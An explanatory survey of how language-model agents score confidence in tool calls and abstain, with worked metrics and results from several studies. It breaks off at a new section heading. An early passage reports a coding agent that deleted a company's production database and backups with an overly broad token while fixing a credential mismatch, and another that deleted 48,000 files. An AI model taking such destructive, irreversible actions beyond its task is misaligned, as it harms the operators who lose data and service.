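# Confidence estimation and abstention for language-model agents that write code and use tools

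## What it means for an agent to be confident, and to abstain

Confidence estimation assigns a system's output a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. When the number is low, the system abstains by withholding the output and then declining, asking a question, trying again or handing the case to a person. Engineers first developed both ideas for machines that sort inputs into classes. Researchers later applied them to language models that answer questions, and only recently to language-model agents, which write code and operate other software. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) covers 120 papers on the subject and its foundations, and reports almost no work on agents before 2024, a surge through 2025 and fast growth into 2026.

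"Confidence" here means a number, however obtained, that anyone can check against a record of what turned out right. The word implies nothing about what goes on inside a model.

### Agents, tool calls and runs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that works in steps. It writes an action, other software carries it out, and the model continues from the result, which comes back as text. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight-booking agent as its example. A customer writes that she needs a flight. The agent asks for her customer number, looks up her record in a database, and may ask about dates, budget or layovers. At some point it must either book a seat or ask another question.

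The lookup and the booking are tool calls, also known as function calls. The developer lists the available functions in the model's input, and the model writes out a structured request such as

`book_flight(customer="C-2081", flight="BA117", date="2026-12-19")`

which the surrounding program reads and executes. A run is the whole sequence, from the customer's first message to the finished booking or the failure to make one. Most papers call it a trajectory.

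A wrong tool call takes effect as soon as the program executes it, whereas a wrong sentence does harm when somebody believes it. Some of these effects are irreversible, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives money transfers and data deletions as examples. A call can also do its damage so quickly that a check is useful only beforehand. In a case from April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the hosting provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted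 our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent had run into a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to fix it, using an access token that gave broader access than the company had realised. The article adds that the company eventually got its data back, and cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. In September, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that another agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

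Many wrong calls are harmless. Reading the wrong file usually wastes a little time. A call with broken syntax never executes, so Ye and colleagues leave such calls out of their main analysis. These calls made up 3.4% of outputs, on average, in the combined set of answerable requests.

A confidence score can apply to one tool call, one program or one whole run. For a call, it estimates how likely it is that the request needs this function with these arguments, and it has to be ready before the call is executed. For a program, it estimates how likely the code is to behave correctly on all the inputs it will receive, including untested ones, but the developer can run the code in isolation as often as she likes before anyone relies on it. For a run, it estimates how likely the task is to end in success. Whether a single step is correct doesn't determine whether the run succeeds. A coding agent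 may write a correct function and still fail because the task was to repair a different one. It may also issue a bad search command, get an error message, issue a better command and succeed.

### Acting above a threshold

Selective prediction is the standard way to turn a score into a decision. Let x be a case, meaning a request together with the output that the agent has produced for it. Let f(x) be the confidence score and t a threshold. The system acts if f(x) ≥ t and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe how this goes:

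coverage = Pr( f(x) ≥ t )

selective risk = Pr( the output is wrong | f(x) ≥ t )

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, so it excludes errors the system avoided by abstaining. Neither figure means much alone, because a system can avoid every error by never acting.

The idea goes back to Chow's work on pattern recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Both papers assume that the underlying probabilities are fully known, which is never true in practice. Over the following decades, many researchers added a reject option to various learning methods. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives the general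 treatment. Its selective classifier consists of a classifier and a selection function g. Coverage is the average of g over the inputs, and risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. The threshold rule above is the special case in which g(x) is 1 when f(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied how low the risk can go. If one rule in a finite set of candidates is exactly right, a learner can guarantee zero errors and, with enough training examples, still accept most inputs. It does this by keeping every candidate that fits the training data and rejecting any input on which those candidates disagree. With infinitely many candidates, the learner may be unable to do both. Even for linear classifiers, there are distributions on which a learner that must never err has to reject every input. Agents don't work in this noise-free setting, but requiring a very small selective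 risk may still produce an agent that hardly ever acts. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes a more practical approach, in which the user sets a tolerable risk and the method looks for the selection rule with the highest coverage that meets it with high probability.

### Ten tool calls

Suppose that an agent has proposed ten tool calls, each with a confidence score, and that somebody has since checked them all.

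| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Six of the ten calls are correct, so accuracy is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.8, the system executes six calls, two of them wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 33%. Executing all ten would give a risk of 40%. The threshold prevents two of the four errors but also blocks two correct calls (numbers 7 and 9).

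| Threshold | Calls executed | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 improves both columns because call 7 happens to be right. Ten cases are too few to produce a smooth curve.

*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right calls above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right call has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Six right calls and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right call has the higher score in 16 pairs, the wrong call has the higher score in six, and two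 pairs are tied (at 0.9 and at 0.8). AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 0.71.

*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Formally, a score c is calibrated if Pr( right | c = p ) = p for every value p that it takes. The ten calls fail this on sight, since their mean confidence is 0.75 and their accuracy 0.60. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the failure. One sorts the cases into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

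ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · | accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ |

The six calls with confidence of 0.8 or above form one group, with a mean confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.22. The other four form a second group, with a mean confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.05. ECE is 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.15. Grouping the same calls by their exact scores gives an ECE of 0.33, so the grouping needs to be reported with the ECE.

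The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. Call 1 contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. Call 3, a confident mistake, contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The mean over all ten is 0.2365. A confidence of 0.6 on every call, which requires no knowledge of any individual call, would give 0.24. The ten confidence scores are barely better than that, despite an AUROC well above chance. Murphy's 1973 decomposition, recounted by Lin and colleagues, shows why. The Brier score equals a miscalibration term, minus a term for how well the confidence separates good cases from bad, plus a term that depends only on the overall accuracy. For the ten calls, grouped by exact confidence, that is 0.1365 − 0.14 + 0.24. The penalty for overconfidence cancels nearly all of the gain from separating good calls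 from bad.

Now suppose a system is right half the time and gives each of its outputs a confidence of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The system executes everything, at a risk of 50%, with any threshold up to 0.5, and nothing with any higher threshold, so the score is useless for deciding when to abstain. Ye and colleagues give this example, and Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy is always calibrated but gives no information about which outputs are correct.

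Confidences can also lose their calibration while keeping their ranking. Halving all ten confidences in the table leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.71 and a threshold of 0.4 has the same effect as 0.8 did before, but the numbers no longer make sense as probabilities. A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated, either. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that in the networks of that time miscalibration got worse even as classification errors fell.

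For abstention, Ye and colleagues treat discrimination as the crucial property and calibration as secondary. That is right as long as one threshold works for every call. When some mistakes do more harm than others, as with a mistaken bank transfer and a mistaken file read, the threshold has to change with the harm, and the score must then be usable as a probability.

### Token probabilities and sampling

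Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole output s for an input x is the product of these:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) · …

This product needs less computation than any other confidence score, since the model computes the token probabilities anyway. But it shrinks as the output gets longer. Twenty tokens with probability 0.98 each give 0.67, and forty give 0.45, even though every token is equally probable in both outputs.

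Software generates text by picking one token at a time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at T = 1, become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and become 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Ye and colleagues judge the greedy output right or wrong, since the system would execute that call, and draw ten more outputs at T = 1 to see how much those vary.

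The spread among samples is evidence about confidence, usually measured by entropy, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is 0 when one output has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. But different strings can mean the same thing, so entropy can overstate uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question of what the capital of France is. A model that gives "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. So does a model that gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, even though its total probability for Paris is 0.9. Adding up the probabilities of outputs that share a meaning before computing the entropy lowers the second figure to 0.33. Tool calls have a milder form of this problem, since two equivalent calls may differ only in argument order or spacing. Kuhn and colleagues also found that temperature can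 significantly affect how well such measures work, because samples have to be diverse enough to reveal uncertainty and accurate enough to be worth comparing.

Oh and colleagues note that many of the strongest commercial models do not consistently provide token probabilities to users. Without these, the remaining options are to compare several samples, which multiplies the compute needed, or to prompt the model for a probability in words or digits, which takes almost no extra compute but has little theory behind it.

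### Ambiguous requests and missing knowledge

A low confidence score can have different causes. If a user writes "delete the old backups", it may be unclear whether "old" means a month or a year, and further training wouldn't settle it. If the user wants a script for an obscure tool and the training data contained almost nothing about it, the request is clear but the model lacks the knowledge. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric and the second epistemic. Lin and colleagues stress that the two call for different responses. When the request is ambiguous, they recommend asking the user, and when knowledge is missing, they recommend searching the documentation or handing the task to someone who knows.

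In principle one can separate the two by comparing several models that fit the training data equally well. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

total = average entropy of each model's own prediction + disagreement between the models

The average entropy of the models' individual predictions is the aleatoric part of the total, and the disagreement between the models (formally, the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters) is the epistemic part. If two models each give probability 0.5 to both possible answers to a question, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If each model is instead certain of a different answer, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 for each answer and the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic. Reporting only the total therefore doesn't distinguish the two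 cases.

The formula measures the epistemic part by disagreement between models, but a company that deploys an agent normally has only one. The epistemic part is then zero, and the formula counts all uncertainty as ambiguity, even when the true cause is missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues list substitutes, including small ensembles made by fine-tuning and classifiers applied to a model's internal states. They also doubt that the division is clean for agents. A tool may return stale or contradictory data, which looks like noise the agent can't reduce, but repeating the query or consulting another source may remove it.

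Oh and colleagues add that uncertainty can be high simply because several actions are equally good, which is harmless and happens at many steps. For example, an agent looking for a bug might assign a probability of 0.5 to opening each of two files first because either is a good choice. From the outside, this looks the same as not knowing what to do, and Oh and colleagues list distinguishing the two cases as an open problem.

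### One step and the whole run

Oh and colleagues also propose a formulation that covers both single steps and runs. A run starts from a task specification E₀ and the user's first message O₀. At each turn i the agent produces an action Aᵢ, the environment moves to a new state Eᵢ, and an observation Oᵢ comes back, which may be a database record, the output of a tool or the user's reply. The state contains the log of the conversation, which the agent can read in full, and the contents of the system's database, which it can see only through tool calls. In symbols:

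Aᵢ ~ P( · | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁ ),  Eᵢ = h( Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ ),  Oᵢ ~ P( · | Aᵢ, Eᵢ )

The action and the observation are random draws, while the update h follows fixed rules. Let U be a measure of uncertainty such as entropy. Step-level uncertainty is the uncertainty of one turn given what came before it. Run-level uncertainty is the joint uncertainty of everything, and because entropies add up along a chain of events, it is a sum:

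U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ]

For the flight agent, the first term covers how vague the customer's request is. The action terms cover what the agent will do next, and the observation terms cover what the database or the customer will send back. Ordinary question answering is the special case with one turn and no observation after it, which leaves U(O₀) + U(A₁ | O₀). Most earlier research measured only the second of these terms, the uncertainty of the answer given the question, and ignored how vague the question was.

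Entropy terms are never negative, so each further turn either raises the total or leaves it unchanged, even when the agent asks a sensible question. The benefit of the question can only appear as smaller terms in later turns. For example, once the customer has named a date, the agent is less uncertain about which flight to book. Oh and colleagues criticize existing ways of combining step scores for missing this reduction in uncertainty.

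They require that a good measure give successful runs lower uncertainty, on average, than failed ones. They say one should expect this from a "calibrated agent", but in the terms used above it is a condition on discrimination. It is a weak condition, because it compares only averages and would still hold if every value were doubled.

Uncertainty about what a run will look like also differs from the probability that it will fail. If an agent has to read four files and is equally likely to choose any of the 24 possible orders, the entropy of its actions is ln 24, about 3.2, even though any order will do. An agent that issues the same wrong command every time has zero entropy and always fails. Deciding whether to stop or continue requires an estimate of the probability that the run will succeed given its history h up to step t, which Lin and colleagues write as R̂(hₜ). This estimate has to be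 available while stopping can still prevent further steps.

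## Scoring a single tool call before it runs

The last chance to abstain from a single tool call comes after the model has written it and before the surrounding program runs it. The program has the text of the call and, if the model is open, the probability of each token in it. It can also sample more calls for the same request, ask the model whether the call is right, or read the model's internal state. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, and scores from the other methods do not easily outperform them.

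### Scores from one call and from several

Suppose the greedy output has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L. The negative log-likelihood of a token, −ln pᵢ, is 0 when the token is certain and grows as its probability falls. Three uncertainty scores follow from it:

sum = Σᵢ −ln pᵢ

average = (1/L) Σᵢ −ln pᵢ

maximum = the largest −ln pᵢ in the call

The sum is the negative log of the whole output's probability. Take a call of 20 tokens in which 18 have probability 1, one has 0.9 and one has 0.6. The sum is 0.62, which corresponds to a probability of 0.54. The maximum is 0.51, or a probability of 0.60. The average is only 0.03, or a probability of 0.97, because the 18 certain tokens each add zero to the sum but still count in the division.

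Other scores need several sampled calls. Predictive entropy averages the per-token negative log-likelihood over the samples and treats every sample as a different output. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, as in the Paris example. One version weights each group by the probabilities of its members. A discrete version uses only the number of members in each group, so it also works when a model's token probabilities are unavailable.

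P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own call being correct. In the version that Ye and colleagues tested, the prompt contains the request, the available functions, the sampled calls as brainstormed ideas, and the greedy call as a possible answer. It also contains two worked examples, one of which swaps the numerator and denominator of a division. The model answers A for true or B for false, and the score is the probability of A. Computing the score requires generating the samples and running the model once more.

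### A comparison on eight open models

Ye and colleagues ran all of these on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public collection of requests with function definitions and reference calls. Its Simple task has 400 requests, such as finding the area of a triangle from its base and height, each with one available function. In Multiple (200 requests), the model has to choose among several functions. In Parallel (200), it has to call a function more than once, for instance to play songs by two artists. Parallel-Multiple (200) combines both requirements. A call is correct if its function and arguments match the reference.

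The eight models are Qwen3-4B, Ministral-8B, three models from the Qwen2.5 family, and three Gemma models. They came out in 2024 and 2025 and have between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters.

A fifth task, Irrelevance, has 240 requests for which the one available function is useless. The right response is to make no call, which leaves nothing to score, so the study kept only the cases in which a model made a call anyway (37 to 215, depending on the model) and counted them all as errors.

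| Score | AUROC, four tasks combined | AUROC, with Irrelevance added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Maximum | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, identical strings grouped | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 |

These are means over the eight models. The last row checks whether longer calls are wrong more often, since that alone would make any score that grows with length look better. Longer calls are wrong slightly more often on the combined tasks.

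The summed score has only a small lead, given that the standard error for a single model on the combined tasks is about 0.025. In a model-by-model comparison with the best form of semantic entropy, the summed score had the higher median AUROC on all ten task sets, but the difference was significant only on the two that include Irrelevance. The safer conclusion is that the ten extra samples gave no improvement. Generating the greedy outputs for all models took about 40 minutes on four A100 processors, and generating the samples took three hours.

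### Why the samples nearly coincide

Sampling works better in ordinary question answering because a model that lacks the answer tends to give a different response each time. A tool call leaves less room for variation, since the function names and parameters are already in the prompt and the format fixes much of the rest. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 on the combined tasks, compared with 0.71 on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups for tool calls and 6.4 for questions.

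One error by Qwen2.5-7B illustrates the consequence. Asked for key events in French history and the market value of two Rodin sculptures, the model wrote three calls and added `year=1882` to the last one, although the sculpture function accepts only a title and an artist. Nearly every token had a probability close to 1. The model was slightly unsure at fewer than five positions, including the token `year`, but the next most likely token there was far less probable. All the sampled calls therefore contained the same mistake and differed only in harmless details such as the type of quotation mark. Grouping these equivalent calls gives a semantic entropy of zero, which indicates complete confidence.

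The summed score does register the dip at `year`. The likelihood always reflects the chance of a different token, but samples can miss it. If a token has a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all contain it 74% of the time, and the samples then don't show the remaining 3%.

### Grouping by syntax tree and counting only the choices

Grouping only identical strings is too strict for tool calls, because two calls that differ only in argument order do the same thing. Ye and colleagues therefore parsed each call into its abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the function and its named arguments, and grouped calls whose trees match. This raised semantic entropy's score from 0.72 to 0.74 on the combined tasks. The median difference across models was positive on nine of the ten task sets, but significant on only one. The usual method for prose, in which a second language model judges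 whether two texts imply each other, scored 0.60 in a trial with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.75 for grouping identical strings.

The second adaptation applies to the summed score. In the Rodin example, the model also divided its probability between `=["` and `=['`, which mean the same thing, and this lowered the likelihood for no good reason. The adapted score leaves such tokens out and adds up only those that carry a choice:

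- whether to call a function or decline
- which function and which parameters to use
- what values to give them
- how many calls and arguments to write

The method ignores equals signs and the later pieces of a function name, because the first piece usually determines the rest. A short set of rules finds the relevant tokens from punctuation alone, without access to the right answer. The rules depend on the output format but are easy to adapt. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 their rules for one format and asked it to write rules for another, the AUROC with its rules differed from the AUROC with their handwritten ones by 0.001 on average.

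Counting only these tokens raised mean AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, but Ye and colleagues do not regard this as an established gain. The median difference across the eight models was zero to three decimal places, so a few models must account for the rise in the mean. Calibration improved more clearly. A smoothed version of expected calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091, because the full sum is underconfident and dropping irrelevant tokens partly corrects this. The maximum was already better calibrated, at 0.075, and improved to 0.053.

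A higher P(True) does not reliably mean that a call is more likely to be correct. Accuracy was about 75% where P(True) was near 0.2, 63% near 0.5 and 90% near 0.8, then declined at higher values. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this if it preserves their order.

### What abstaining buys

On Parallel-Multiple, the hardest of the four answerable tasks, the models got 79% of requests right. When the system declined the 30% with the highest uncertainty, measured on the choice-carrying tokens, accuracy on the rest rose to 86%. For every 100 requests, the system would execute 70 calls and make about 10 errors, compared with 21 errors if it executed everything. The 30 blocked calls would include about 11 that were wrong and 19 that were right. Blocking 30 at random would catch about six errors.

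Accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96% on Simple, and by about ten percentage points on the sets that include Irrelevance. These gains are useful, but an error rate of 14% is still far too high for bank transfers. Greater caution also has limits, since even the most certain tenth of calls on Parallel-Multiple were only 93% accurate.

AUROC is slightly misleading for choosing between scores, because it covers the whole range of scores while an abstaining system acts on the uncertain end. Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the achievable error reduction each score delivers when the system rejects up to 30% of calls. The plain sum delivered 40% and semantic entropy with syntax trees 43%. The sum over choice-carrying tokens delivered 44%, without the sampling that semantic entropy needs.

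More varied or more numerous samples also narrow the gap. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 added up to 0.04 to the AUROC of semantic entropy with syntax trees, enough to match the adapted sum on most answerable tasks. Tripling the number of samples to 30 added between 0.01 and 0.03, and 40 samples gave no further gain. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09, because the samples then agree even more. On Irrelevance, sampling still scored lower at every setting.

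When token probabilities are unavailable, sampling alone works almost as well. Using the share of the ten samples that fall into the largest syntax-tree group as the confidence score gave an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined tasks. The study did not test whether these results hold for the strongest models. Its requests are all single-turn, so it also did not test calls in the middle of a long run.

### A filter trained on repeated calls

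In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to judge how far repeated calls disagree, whereas the scores above come from fixed formulas. The agent answers the same request two to five times. Software converts each call into a vector, measures the spread of the vectors in several ways, and passes the results to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The classifier can also use token probabilities and the model's final internal state when they are available. If the estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the call with "I don't know".

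To measure the benefit, they count a correct call as +1, a wrong call as −1 and an abstention as 0:

score = (C − I) / N

where C is the number of correct calls, I the number of incorrect ones and N the total. Always abstaining scores 0. A set of repeats counts as correct only if every call in it is correct, so the unfiltered score tends to fall as the number of repeats rises. On some test sets this offset the benefit of the additional evidence.

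The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024.

| Test set | No filter | Text of the calls | Plus token probabilities | Plus internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Python | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Simple, Java | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Irrelevance | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| APIGen | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

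When the filter used only text, it made the agent slightly worse on the easy Python requests, presumably because it blocked too many good calls. On Irrelevance, it barely helped until it had the token probabilities, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that sampling is weak on that task. On Java, the agent with the full filter did slightly worse than one that never acts.

Broecker and colleagues built the training data by having GPT-4.1-mini write five new questions for each request in four of the leaderboard's Python tasks, keeping the functions and the right answers. They then tested on the original requests, so good results on Parallel-Multiple and the Python version of Simple may partly reflect this overlap. The rise from 0.34 to 0.54 on APIGen is better evidence because that data comes from elsewhere. Filters trained on one model's calls also worked on calls from two other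 models, mostly with a small loss in performance.

### Reading the model's layers

A language model computes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, tested whether the path through the layers indicates a bad call. Their idea was that a call which takes shape gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that changes abruptly at the end. The method has three steps:

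1. Convert the hidden states of every intermediate layer into text, as if that layer were the last.
2. Measure how similar each of these texts is to the final call.
3. Give the similarities and the probability of the call to a classifier that estimates the chance of its being right.

Roughly the first two-thirds of the layers yield gibberish. Recognizable fragments of the call appear only in the last third.

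Subramani and colleagues also proposed a measure called expected tool-calling utility. A correct call scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong call scores −c. Executing a call that has probability p of being right has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c, which is positive when p > c / (1 + c). The "I Don't Know" score is the special case c = 1. Unlike AUROC, this measure penalizes miscalibrated confidence scores, because the system compares them directly with the threshold.

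They trained the classifier on 1,500 calls to 50 APIs and tested it on 750 more. These are the results for Llama3-8B, the first of three Llama models from 2024. "Recalibrated" means they replaced each raw probability with the accuracy of similar training cases.

| Cost of a wrong call | Threshold | Raw probability | Recalibrated probability | MICE, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
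| 1 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −0.323 | 0.000 | 0.024 |

When the penalty for a wrong call is small, almost any confidence score works, because the best policy is to execute nearly every call. When the penalty is nine times the reward for a correct call, relying on the raw probability is much worse than making no calls, and recalibration only raises the result to zero, the same as making no calls. With MICE, the system executes a few calls and gains the equivalent of 24 correct calls per 1,000 requests. On the smallest model, Llama3.2-3B, the gain from MICE at this penalty was 0.013 and not significant.

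Token probability remained the random forest's most important input, about three times as important as any single layer. For an interface absent from the training data, MICE did no better than the recalibrated probability. The layers therefore help mainly where a developer has labeled examples for the tools being called. A few hundred may be enough, since the random forest trained on 300 examples beat a recalibrated probability fitted on all 1,500.

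A simpler method from Amazon, described in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), trains a small network on the last layer's hidden states at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. It needs only the forward pass that generates the call. The network separated correct calls from incorrect ones with 86% accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Checking whether three repeated calls agree was about 94% or 95% accurate for all three models.

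However, accuracy overstates how well any method works when errors are rare. For the Qwen model, the repeated-call check caught 45% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms, which implies that about 11% of calls were wrong. If the network was tested on the same mix of cases, a rule that never raised an alarm would have beaten it with 89% accuracy. Healy and colleagues did not include the summed likelihood in the comparison, so their results do not conflict with the finding that it matches sampling.

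### Whether to call a tool at all

So far we have assumed that the model has already decided to make a call, but it may not need one. A model can add 20 and 20 without a calculator, and each needless call takes time and costs money. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this decision. Its 18 environments cover calculations, factual questions and procedures such as tracing a program, each at three levels of difficulty. The hard factual questions are about invented people and events, so the model can't answer them from memory.

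In one study, researchers had the model attempt every training task without tools and labeled the tasks it failed as needing a tool. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict this label from the hidden states of all layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. On 2,250 test tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B.

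To use the prediction, the software starts the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool" and lets the model continue. At a threshold of 0.5, this removed 38% of tool calls on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The largest share of the removed calls came from easy tasks and the smallest from hard tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive removed a similar number of calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points overall and by 11.1 on hard tasks, where the models needed the tools. Accuracy fell more than average for Llama-3.1-8B, from 79.5% to 69.7%.

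Sun and colleagues tested three other signals on Qwen3-4B with the same procedure. Self-ask uses the probability that the model outputs "No" when the prompt is whether it can do the task without tools. Verbalized confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model outputs for the same question. The first-token signal is the probability that the first token of the response opens a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with self-ask and 85.6% with the first-token signal. Verbalized confidence had so many tied values that three of its five cutoffs produced identical behavior. At a stricter cutoff, verbalized confidence reached 82.4% accuracy with 0.52 calls per task, while the probe reached 84.8% with 0.46.

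The probe was trained on 900 labeled tasks from the same environments, while the other signals had no training, so it should have some advantage. It may also rely on surface features. Hard multiplications in this benchmark have enormous operands, which a probe could detect without any information about what the model can do. Two results suggest that surface features are not the whole explanation. Within the medium tasks alone, AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.91. A second probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, did somewhat worse than the original at a comparable number of calls, 82.2% against 84.8%. Sun and colleagues concede that this does not rule out surface cues. When the original probe was applied without retraining to six sets of search questions, its AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.80. This evidence does not justify the word "know" in the paper's title, though a developer with labeled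 tasks could still use the probe.

### Uncertainty in what the tool returns

A correct tool call can return a wrong result. If a database holds an outdated account number, the model may copy it into a payment request while assigning every token a probability near 1, and no score based on the model alone will reveal the error. Lin and colleagues make this point more generally about noisy tools and changing environments.

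Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, add the tool's uncertainty to the model's. For a question x, the model writes a call a, the tool returns z and the model gives an answer y. If the answer depends on the call only through the result, the entropy of the answer is

H(y|x) = H(a|x) + H(z|a) + H(y|z,x) − H(a|x,y) − H(z|y,a)

The first three terms are the uncertainty of the call, the result and the final answer. The last two subtract the part that makes no difference to the answer, and they are very hard to compute. The paper therefore considers cases in which the question fully determines the call and the answer closely follows the result. The two terms for the call then roughly cancel, the last term is close to zero, and what remains is

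H(y|x) ≈ H(z|a) + H(y|z,x)

In one test, a question gives the measurements of an iris, says that Sarah collects one species and Emma another, and asks who will want the flower. The model has to get the species from a classifier. With Llama-3-8B, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.81 for the tool's entropy alone and 0.62 for the semantic entropy of the final answer alone. On a diabetes task with Mistral-7B, the combined score and the tool's entropy alone both reached 0.78.

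The experiment favors the method, because the classifier was a simulation that guessed at random in half the cases and gave high entropy whenever it did. Real tools rarely provide a measure of their own reliability, and a database lookup provides no entropy to add. When Lymperopoulos and Sarathy replaced the classifier with document retrieval and used the spread of the relevance scores as the tool's entropy, the gains were smaller, and for Mistral-7B the uncertainty of the final answer alone worked better. The approximation also leaves out the uncertainty of the call itself, so it can't replace the scores used to decide whether to execute a call.

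The type of tool can also change how confident a model says it is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence on questions it got wrong with and without tools. On Natural Questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.90 with web search and 0.95 after training to use search. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.92 with a code interpreter and 0.87 after training. Xuan and colleagues argue that retrieved text inflates confidence because it is noisy and ambiguous, whereas running code gives deterministic feedback on the model's reasoning. They did not test this explanation separately, and the comparison covers one small model. If the difference holds more widely, an agent's stated confidence needs separate calibration for each kind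 of tool.

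## Scoring a program by comparing sampled versions

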